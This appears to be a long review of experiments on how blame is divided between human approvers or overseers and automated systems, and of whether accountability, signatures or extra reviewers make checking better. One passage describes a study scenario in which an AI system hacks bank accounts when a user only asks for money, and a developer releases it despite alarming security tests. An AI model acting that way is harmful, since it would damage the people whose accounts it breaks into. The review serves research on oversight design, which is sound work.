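Participants also explained their ratings, mostly by arguing that Robyn should have been supervising, or had chosen to use such a car knowing what that involved. Some mentioned the manual, much as the court did in the 1962 autopilot case. The few who pointed out that people lose concentration easily and react slowly blamed Robyn less. The researchers had told participants nothing about how badly people supervise automation, and 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove such cars. Better-informed participants might have judged differently.

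Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. Their results are a little less damning than that suggests, because a driver who chooses to read the news is partly at fault for being unable to react. But that doesn't explain why participants showed Robyn no sympathy for a wandering mind.

The question participants answered, "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?", was also ambiguous. The researchers deliberately left it broad enough to cover causal, legal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who thought that supervising the car was Robyn's job could answer 90 without believing that Robyn deserved much blame. Approvers face the same ambiguity, because someone asked who was responsible for a release can simply give the name on the form without considering whether that person did anything wrong.

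### When the machine errs too

When a defective release reaches users, usually both the approver and the automated tests have passed it. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied a similar situation in five experiments, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In their stories, a car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and each story ended in a death.

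In some versions the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver more than the main driver, by around 60 points in the first two experiments, and it hardly mattered which of them was human. In other versions the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both had erred, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

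The gap was in the same direction in every experiment, but its size varied a lot. It was about 17 points in the first two experiments and 11 in the fourth. It was under 4 points in the third, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and under 3 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants. Quoting only the 17-point figure therefore overstates the gap.

In the first experiment, participants gave the machine side (the car or the company that designed it) an average of 68 points when machines filled both roles, but 57 when a human was the second driver, although the machine had done exactly the same thing. The second experiment found a similar drop, from 76 for a fully automated car to 60 for one with a human monitor. These results are good support for Elish's claim that the human operator protects the technology. If the effect carries over to releases, a company could make its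 pipeline look less culpable by adding a sign-off, even if the approver never stopped anything.

Acting last didn't consistently attract more blame in these experiments. Approvers may therefore risk blame more because they are human than because they are the final step in the pipeline.

Awad and colleagues worried that juries who think this way would let makers of faulty automation off too lightly. They describe how, after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though a later investigation found no evidence for them.

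### A loan officer beside an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was a human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. Some imagined themselves as the human team member, while others judged an employee.

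| Study and harm | Person judged | Share beside a human | Share beside an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, discrimination | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| 2, falsified finances | An employee | 51 | 65 |
| 2, filing error | An employee | 54 | 65 |
| 3, irresponsible lending | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
| 4, discrimination | An employee | 55 | 64 |
| 4, discrimination | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

The human's share was higher beside an AI every time, by 7 to 14 points. (The paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified finances, so the largest gap may be 13.) Surprisingly, this happened even when participants judged themselves, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves and could easily have blamed the AI. Still, participants beside an AI in the first study gave themselves slightly less than half of the blame. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence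 is reshaping accountability* describes an experiment on marketing decisions, which also suggested that working with AI makes people feel more responsible.

Nyilasy and colleagues favour an explanation based on perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to be to act on its own judgement. Participants thought the human had more autonomy than the AI, and those who saw a bigger difference put more responsibility on the human. In the second study, the human's share of the responsibility rose by 12 points on average, and perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of those points. They also tested whether the AI threatened people's self-worth and whether it seemed to lack a mind, but neither explained the effect.

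The team did not preregister the studies, so nobody can check whether it settled on its hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen an autonomy rating that justified their previous answer.

The slider is a bigger problem. In the second study, most participants stayed near the middle when there were two humans, but with an AI the answers were about twice as spread out in the version with serious harm. Some of those who put everything on the human probably believe that software can't be responsible for anything, so their answers don't show that they thought the employee had behaved worse.

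If perceived autonomy matters, people would likely blame release approvers more than these loan officers. Few people would think automated tests are free to choose anything, so the approver would look like the only one who made a decision.

### How overseers judge themselves

In the preregistered drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants did the job and then judged their own responsibility. Those left with a single action felt less responsible than the rest, but they did not hold the system's developer any more responsible.

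The participants with one action also made faster and more accurate decisions in the nine earlier emergencies, because the action the simulated AI left them was always the right one. This complicates the design of approval gates, since the setup that led to the best decisions also made overseers feel least responsible for them.

These overseers felt less responsible when they lost control, but outsiders blamed Robyn just as much when Robyn was less able to act. An approver with forty approvals due by noon may feel they are only pressing a button, then find out after a failure that others think they made the decision. Such approvers would underestimate the blame they risk and might sign too readily.

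The experiments differ in more than who was judging, so the contrast isn't clean. Faas and colleagues took away options, while Beckers and colleagues left Robyn with the steering wheel and took away only alertness. Nyilasy's fourth study compared the two perspectives directly. Participants beside an AI gave themselves 56 points and another employee 64, and the gap was about as large when the teammate was human. So people go only moderately easier on themselves, and AI doesn't seem to be the reason.

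The existence of an override may explain more. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people blamed a self-driving car or its maker, instead of the person inside, when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override button. When the car had an override, people blamed the driver about as much as if the driver had been steering all along. They seem to care much more about whether the override exists than about whether anybody could have used it in time.

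The drone overseers were harder to mislead, since being free to reject every action did not make up for having only one to choose. Faas and colleagues call a useless option of this kind a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer one. Customers probably won't know when an approver's "Reject" button is a pseudo-choice, although the approver will.

### A nurse who has to authorise the decision

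*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports the two experiments closest to an approver's position, with 780 participants. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff who designed the system, and the board that commissioned it.

In one version, the AI's decisions took effect only if the nurse authorised them. In another, the nurse monitored the system and intervened when necessary. In a third, the nurse had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, and only removing the nurse's control made a large difference.

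This matters because policies often treat required approval as a much stronger form of human control than monitoring. If the public sees no difference, a company can't expect a mandatory signature to clarify who was responsible any better than a monitoring duty would. The finding also suggests that signing adds little blame for an approver who was already supposed to be watching.

The second experiment varied the quality of the control arrangements. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations the relevant people would think decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood what it could do. In the bad version, it did not meet these requirements. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the arrangements were bad, but did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

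An approver who proves that the gate was badly designed should therefore expect people to blame others as well, without blaming the approver any less. This finding rests on one story about one hospital, though, and the abstract gives few of the ratings.

### Results that point the other way

Machines can also shield people. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with real money at a German university. The 149 participants each solved ten picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. The delegate was another participant for some and, for others, an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the participants did. The people whose money was at stake specified in advance how much they would add to or take from the chooser's pay in each case, up to €4 either way.

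On average they gave a small reward even for failure. In the group with the algorithm, choosers whose own answers failed got about €0.85, and those whose algorithm failed got €1.30. In the group with human delegates, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. So choosers were treated somewhat more leniently when they delegated to the algorithm, but apparently not when they delegated to a person.

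The evidence is fairly weak. If there were no real effect, a difference as large as the one for the algorithm would still arise by chance about 4% of the time, and Feier and colleagues do not report directly testing whether the algorithm protected choosers better than a human delegate did. Still, theirs is the only one of these experiments in which blaming somebody cost that person money.

Feier's choosers gave up the decision entirely, as an executive does when automating a company's releases. An approver still makes the decision, at least officially. Both sets of results could therefore hold in the same company, with automation protecting the executive who introduced it and exposing the approver to blame.

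Other experiments suggest that people do blame those higher up when the person on the spot had little to do with the harm. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared the blame given to ordinary drivers and soldiers with the blame given to people who left the job to an autonomous car or a robot soldier. Participants blamed the drivers and soldiers more. The less involved the humans were, or the less they knew about the programming that led to the harm, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. This happened both when participants rated each party separately and when they divided a total amount of blame among them, so the question format doesn't explain it.

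Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, in which a human and a machine each acted independently in settings such as driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

This is consistent with Awad's results, where participants also blamed whichever driver, human or machine, made the only mistake. They blamed the human more when both drivers had erred, and participants in the bank studies did the same when nobody could tell who had erred. So a person may be most at risk of blame while the facts are unclear, which is also when Elish thinks moral crumple zones form. An incident review that quickly establishes who broke which rule might protect a careful approver.

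Whether people think an approver has broken a norm would depend on what they think the approver's duty is. If they think it is to follow a checklist, an approver who followed it has broken no norm. If they think it is to keep defects away from users, every failed release is a violation.

### A developer who releases too early

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) reviewed earlier research on whether people blame humans or AI more and found mixed results. In some studies of automated cars, people blamed the system more than the human. In a farming scenario, people blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision, and in healthcare they judged the two about equally. The review also covers *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025), in which the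 321 participants tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI in everyday collaboration.

Carro and Lagnado then ran five experiments of their own about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When a user asked it only to "generate money quickly", participants gave the AI 74 points of blame and the user 50. When the user told it to break into the accounts, the user got 87 and the AI 47. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank. That human got 94 points, 20 more than the AI received for the same decision.

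The fourth experiment added the AI's developer and is the most similar to a release decision. In one version, security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not done enough security testing. Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame in the first version and 82 in the second, which is not a significant difference. In the second version, the developer got more blame than the AI that did the hacking.

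Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm, but didn't blame that developer more than the one who hadn't seen them. Most evidently wouldn't accept "we never checked" as an excuse, and critics of the strict view of careless ignorance also reject it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the user was malicious in the first version and careless in the second.

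In the story where the user had only asked for money, the user's blame also fell, from 50 to 36, once participants learned what the developer had done. In a further experiment, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, lowered the user's blame to 28. Participants seem to have spread blame over whatever the story mentioned, although nobody had asked them to divide a fixed amount.

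How much people blame an approver may depend heavily on who else appears in the account of a failure. A report that mentions who wrote the tests, who set the pass marks and who decided how many approvals were due by noon would probably draw some blame away from the approver, while a headline that mentions only the signature would probably add to it. Wording can matter too. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) found that describing an AI as the one acting affects how people assign responsibility.

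### How far an approver resembles these people

None of these experiments includes a named person who signs off on a software release or a new AI model, so applying their results to approvers is extrapolation.

Robyn had no time to think, so outsiders who refused to excuse Robyn would have even less reason to excuse an approver, who can usually wait. But Robyn was sitting in the car that crashed, and an approver is several steps removed from the harm. The loan officers did office work alongside an automated system, as approvers do, but they shared the decision with it and had no formal final say. Only the drone overseers supervised anything, and they had seven seconds to choose an action.

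The nurse's authorisation is the closest equivalent to signing off a release, but the nurse decides about one patient at a time, while a release may affect every customer at once. Carro and Lagnado's developer did make a release decision, but the story doesn't name an approver, and the misconduct was flagrant. The 78 and 82 points are probably too high for an ordinary approver who saw only passed checks, because that person neither ignored a warning nor decided to skip the tests.

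Nearly all the people who judged blame in these experiments were members of the public. Customers might well react the same way. An approver usually has more to fear from a manager, who knows how long the approval queue was but may also have set its length.

In a direct test, participants could read one of three versions of the faulty discount release. In the first, it goes out automatically once the tests pass. In the second, an approver signs after seeing only the green ticks, and in the third, the approver also has a full test report. Participants would then rate separately how much they blame the approver, the developers and the company. If they blamed the company less when somebody signed, the signature would be protecting the company. If they blamed the approver equally with and without the report, they would be ignoring what the approver could know. Nyilasy and colleagues already list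 explicit "approval required" policies among the conditions they want researchers to study. The experiment could be small, since Beckers and colleagues needed only 250 people for five versions of their story.

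## Experiments on whether accountability makes people check better

Much of the case for naming an approver depends on the claim that people are more careful when they could be blamed for a mistake. If that is right, people who expect to justify a decision should look at more evidence and catch more errors than people who don't. Psychologists have been testing this since the early 1980s, and it holds only under certain conditions.

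### Thinking before and after committing

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the standard review of the research. Tetlock later described the helpful conditions in an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. He said people have to expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. It helps if they think the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. Tetlock added that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

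*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why the conditions matter. In the experiment, 325 participants were asked to write down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. About half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest afterwards.

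Coders then scored how complex the thoughts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of capital punishment scored 1. Someone who wanted to punish terrible crimes but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a person had to give some explanation of how such considerations fit together.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
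| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking clearly more complex only when they didn't know the audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position. Among people who had already taken a position, accountability made thinking simpler, because they mostly looked for reasons they were right. Advance warning was not enough, since all the accountable participants had learned about the conversation with their audience before taking a position. They also had to think before taking one.

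Participants who knew the audience's views and wrote their thoughts first moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, they averaged 5.48 when the audience was liberal and 4.36 when it was conservative, compared with 4.80 for people who expected no conversation.

The best result was only half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Political opinions also have no correct answer, so the experiment measured how people thought, not whether they caught mistakes.

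### An approver's audience

An approver whom the company questions only after a failure meets few of these conditions. Before the release, the approver usually knows that the manager wants it to go out on time, and agreeing takes the least effort. Professionals also behave this way. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

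After a failure, the approver again knows the audience's view, but now everybody thinks the release should have been stopped. The approver can't take back the signature and will probably put most of their effort into justifying it. The effect may be worse if the approver thinks the reviewers have no right to judge the decision. Lerner and Tetlock warned, in a review quoted by Beck, that people who feel this way may defend their views more vigorously or disengage.

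Approvers know in advance that they might have to answer for a release, but the risk for any one release is small. In the earlier example of a thousand releases, an approver who answers only for failures would have to explain roughly one in 67 approvals.

A company could get closer to the helpful conditions with little effort by requiring approvers to write down what might go wrong before the "Approve" button becomes available. Somebody with no stake in the delivery date could then read a random sample of these notes and question the approvers about them, including for releases that caused no trouble. This extrapolates from political opinions to software, but approvers would at least have to think about the risks before committing to a decision.

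### Judging the method or the result

The company also has to decide whether to judge approvers on how they made the decision (process accountability) or only on whether the release worked (outcome accountability). Under process accountability, the company would check, for example, whether an approver read the test report and asked how to undo the release.

Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which process accountability made people more attentive, better at estimating probabilities, and less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. One explanation is that people who answer for results alone feel more stress. Another is that demanding good results doesn't show people how to get them.

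Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of one that anybody could accept. Employees generally know, because the organisation has a procedure, and it is safest for them to follow it even if it is poor. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who were accountable for their process usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that somebody valued their opinion, while those who were accountable for outcomes sometimes got only a bonus for being right.

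The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, recruited 1,850 people, mostly well-educated Americans, and offered them 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned participants to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the participant's written reasoning.

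Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the correct answer a 75% chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, people held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, those held accountable for process scored 0.33, and those held accountable for both scored 0.30.

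The gap between individual forecasters was smaller. It was close to zero on the early questions and widened later, probably because people accountable for results were freer to learn what worked. But the process group wrote more useful explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts about 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's explanations.

In a separate comparison, forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, while those who were not accountable for anything scored 0.41. This large difference overstates the effect of accountability because the second group received no feedback on their forecasts, which gave them much less chance to learn from their mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The second group also had no training, but the researchers found that training made no significant difference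 to accuracy.

Forecasters in the outcome group got scores about three times a month, for questions with clear answers. Approvers learn much less from results because failures are rare and some defects take months to surface. When an approver stops a release, it never reaches users, so nobody finds out whether stopping it was a mistake. Holding approvers accountable for outcomes would therefore partly reward luck.

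People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how division managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose every year, changed the timing of shipments to keep earnings rising. An approver with a target for failure rates could lower the rate by approving dozens of harmless text changes as separate releases.

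Process accountability can turn into a ritual of ticking boxes. Chang and colleagues point out that the more precisely an organisation can state its guidelines, the more easily it can hand the job to an algorithm. If a company can write down exactly what an approver must check, it should probably turn most of those checks into automated tests. The approver is then left with judgement, which is harder to assess from a checklist. A mixture of the two kinds of accountability therefore seems best for sign-off, and in the tournament the mixture reduced accuracy only slightly.

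### Students and pilots with automated aids

Unlike forecasters, who start from a question, an approver starts from a pipeline that has already recommended release. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how an automated aid changes what people notice. She had 80 students complete eight simulated flights, in which they tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons at certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that told them about events and recommended responses.

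The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of these on average. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The students believed the aid was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so a belief that it was perfect doesn't explain why they followed it. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 89 against 84.

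Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that participants in flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the most encouraging finding for named sign-off, because the participants could check the machine against other information and often didn't bother.

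The benefit of accountability did not hold up well with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back through the data. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable would not necessarily help.

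The pilots may also have felt accountable already. People who fly passengers expect to answer for their mistakes, so a researcher's instructions might not add much. Experienced approvers are probably more like these pilots than like students. A company that adds a name to the form may find that its conscientious approvers were already careful and that the others don't change.

Two smaller studies are more favourable, though neither is strong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. People using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time are often reminded to check it.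 Only 2% of the thousand releases were defective, so an approver could follow the pipeline for weeks without seeing it fail.

Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), tested 40 people who shared resources with an automated partner in a simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether the experiment made anybody feel accountable.

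### Telling people they are responsible

The study by Kupfer and colleagues is the closest to a sign-off form, because it tested the sort of statement a company might print above the signature. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the system had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

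All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. Another group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The statement about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible was 3.50, against 2.64 in the group given only the description.

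| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of five, first job | Correct choices out of five, second job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Statement of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning about errors nearly doubled the number of detailed pages that participants opened for the first job. For the second job, it significantly increased their use of the deepest level of the dashboard, which held transcripts of chatbot interviews. The warning made no significant difference on many other measures.

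Neither message led to significantly better choices. The task may have been too easy, since every group averaged more than four out of five right. People who checked more tended to choose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49 for the pages where the errors were visible, so checking probably helped. Participants who read the responsibility statement opened slightly more of the detailed pages than those who read only the description. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect of responsibility.

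Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a sentence such as "I accept responsibility for this release" changes behaviour. People learned from the warning that the system makes mistakes, but the statement of responsibility was only about their own position. Telling approvers "The tests missed three defects last month" would probably help them more than reminding them that their name is on the form.

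Kupfer and colleagues mention another possible explanation: people in any experiment expect somebody to evaluate them. If even the group that received only the description felt observed, the groups differed less in how observed they felt than their instructions suggest. This applies to most accountability experiments, so they could underestimate the effect of naming a previously anonymous approver.

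### Penalties and advice from a language model

Approvers may also fear losing money or their job, which is a different kind of pressure from having to explain themselves. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a penalty on 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person first decided alone, then saw a prediction from a simple AI classifier and could change their answer. The researchers chose the 24 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and some read an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could write an explanation for either answer, so a fluent explanation didn't indicate that the AI was right.

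Everybody earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and for another third they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The penalty did not make people better at resisting bad advice. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, participants kept their answer less often under the penalty, by about 6% when the advice had no explanation and 8% when it had one from ChatGPT. The time limit did more harm, significantly reducing people's ability both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice when ChatGPT's explanations came with it. Approvers with forty releases to sign by noon face both kinds of pressure, and they also read fluent explanations if an AI system summarises each release.

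The effects of pressure were mixed, and nobody in this experiment had to justify a decision. But the task resembles a poorly designed approval gate because the participants had little knowledge of their own to set against the AI's advice. People can hardly tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with an accuracy of about 55% in earlier research. Punishing participants for mistakes made them want more to be right but didn't give them a better way to judge the reviews.

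### The signature itself

None of these experiments tested the effect of signing one's name by itself. In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked the accountable participants to sign, to make them feel more personally accountable, and told the anonymous ones to use a five-digit number. But the accountable participants also expected a recorded conversation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the signature. Accountable participants who began by writing their thoughts didn't sign until they had finished, so their more complex thinking must have come from expecting the conversation.

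In a 2012 paper that has since been retracted, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before they started, than if they signed at the bottom. Some government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers published new experiments, including a close repeat of one of the originals, and found no effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong signs that somebody had fabricated the data in one of its experiments, on the mileages that drivers reported to a car insurer.

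A company should therefore not expect better approvals from moving the signature to the top of its release form. The retraction is weaker evidence about whether to require a signature at all, because those experiments mainly tested where people should sign. They also studied honesty, and an approver who misses a defect is usually not lying.

### What extra effort can find

Accountability helped most when people were neglecting evidence that was available to them. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them, and Kupfer's recruiters could open the applicants' pages. An approver who has a good test report but doesn't open it is in the same position, and might well read it if they expected to be questioned about it.

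More effort can't uncover evidence that isn't there. Tetlock and Mellers make this point about intelligence analysts judging whether a country is secretly developing nuclear weapons. Unless accountability improves the analysts' skill or information, it can only change which mistakes they make, as with the stricter approver in the earlier example.

Suppose that only eight of the 20 defective releases in that example show any sign of trouble on the approver's screen. An approver who catches six of those eight could catch two more by trying harder. The remaining 12 look exactly like good releases, so an approver could stop them only by stopping good releases as well. For the approver to tell them apart, the company would have to provide new information, such as results from running each release on a small share of live traffic.

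More effort can also do some harm. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information of little value, and others in which they became more risk-averse. A worried approver might delay an urgent security fix because of a harmless warning in the report.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest adding errors to a decision-support system and pointing out the ones people miss. A company could do the same with releases, as long as it kept the planted defects away from users. Approvers would get regular feedback, which they otherwise lack, and the company would learn how many visible defects they catch. It could then require a name on a random half of the approvals and compare how many defects approvers catch with and without one. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, and none involved software releases.

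The experiments also provide little evidence about habit. Wilkins noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, and most of the experiments with automated aids lasted a few hours at most. The forecasting tournament lasted ten months, but its participants kept getting new scores, whereas an approver may sign several releases a day for years and hear nothing about most of them.

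## Models and experiments on several people checking the same work

A company that doubts whether one approver will catch a bad release can ask for a second or third. How much this helps depends on what the approvers can see and how carefully each one checks when they know others are checking too.

### The case for more approvers

If a checker finds a defect with probability p, they miss it with probability 1 − p. If n people check independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

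1 − (1 − p)^n

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of a person who finds 70% of defects. Two such people would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%.

The formula assumes that people miss errors independently of one another, that each works as hard as they would alone, that all of them check, and that a single objection stops the release. On GitHub, one approval can be enough even if a team lists six reviewers, so the other five may never look.

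Approvers who all read the same test report are not independent. In the earlier example of 20 defective releases, only eight showed signs of trouble on the screen, and the approver caught six of those, or 30% of all 20. The formula greatly overstates how much adding approvers with the same screen would help.

| Approvers | Bad releases stopped, by the formula | Bad releases stopped, same screen |
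| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 8.0 |

Ten approvers would still let the other 12 through. More approvers also mean more false alarms. If each approver independently stops 5% of good releases, three will stop about 14% between them.

The assumption about effort is just as doubtful. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated what would happen if people put in less effort as their team grew. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's summary in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, if each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams end up doing worse. If one person working alone catches 90% of defects, and everyone's rate drops by 15 percentage points with each person added, two people together catch 94%, as do three, but four catch 91% and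 five only 83%.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Sagan assumed the drop in effort, but one can be derived using game theory. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which a whole group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice. In a release, the sacrifice could be reading the full test report. Suppose a reviewer who reads it gives up time and effort worth c, and that if anybody reads it, the group avoids a failure and every reviewer gains b, which is more than c. Each reviewer would prefer that somebody else read it, but would rather read it than have nobody do so.

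If the reviewers are all alike and can't coordinate, the natural solution is a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all read with the same probability and none of them can gain by changing it. Let q be the probability that a given reviewer does not read the report. A reviewer who reads it gets b − c for certain. One who doesn't gets b unless the other n − 1 reviewers also skip it, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. These two amounts must be equal, because otherwise everybody would switch to the better option. So q^(n−1) = c/b, and the chance that nobody reads the report is

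q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results if reading costs a fifth of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.2.

| Reviewers | Chance that a given reviewer reads the report | Chance that nobody does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A single reviewer always reads the report, because the benefit of reading it, b, exceeds the effort, c. As the group grows, the chance that nobody reads it rises towards 20%. The reviewers don't benefit from sharing the work, since each gains b − c on average, the same as if they read every report themselves.

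In this model, fear of blame helps. If signing makes reviewers twice as keen to avoid a failure, c/b falls to 0.1, and the chance that none of five reviewers reads the report falls from 13% to about 6%. But assigning the job to one of the five reduces that chance to zero without relying on fear of blame.

The game also has equilibria in which one person always reads the report and the others never do. These waste no effort, but the group has to know who that person is. Naming a reviewer can settle this, though groups sometimes settle it themselves. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* reports that when one member has lower costs than the rest, groups coordinate on that member. For the discount release, that member might be whoever knows the pricing code best.

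The model fits best when a request goes to a whole team, nobody can tell whether a colleague has opened the report, and one careful reading would be enough. It can also fit a release that needs five signatures, because people can sign without reading. It fits badly when the report is so difficult that one reader might miss the defect, because a second reading could then catch it. It also does not describe people who check in sequence and see each other's results, or colleagues who work together every week and can take turns.

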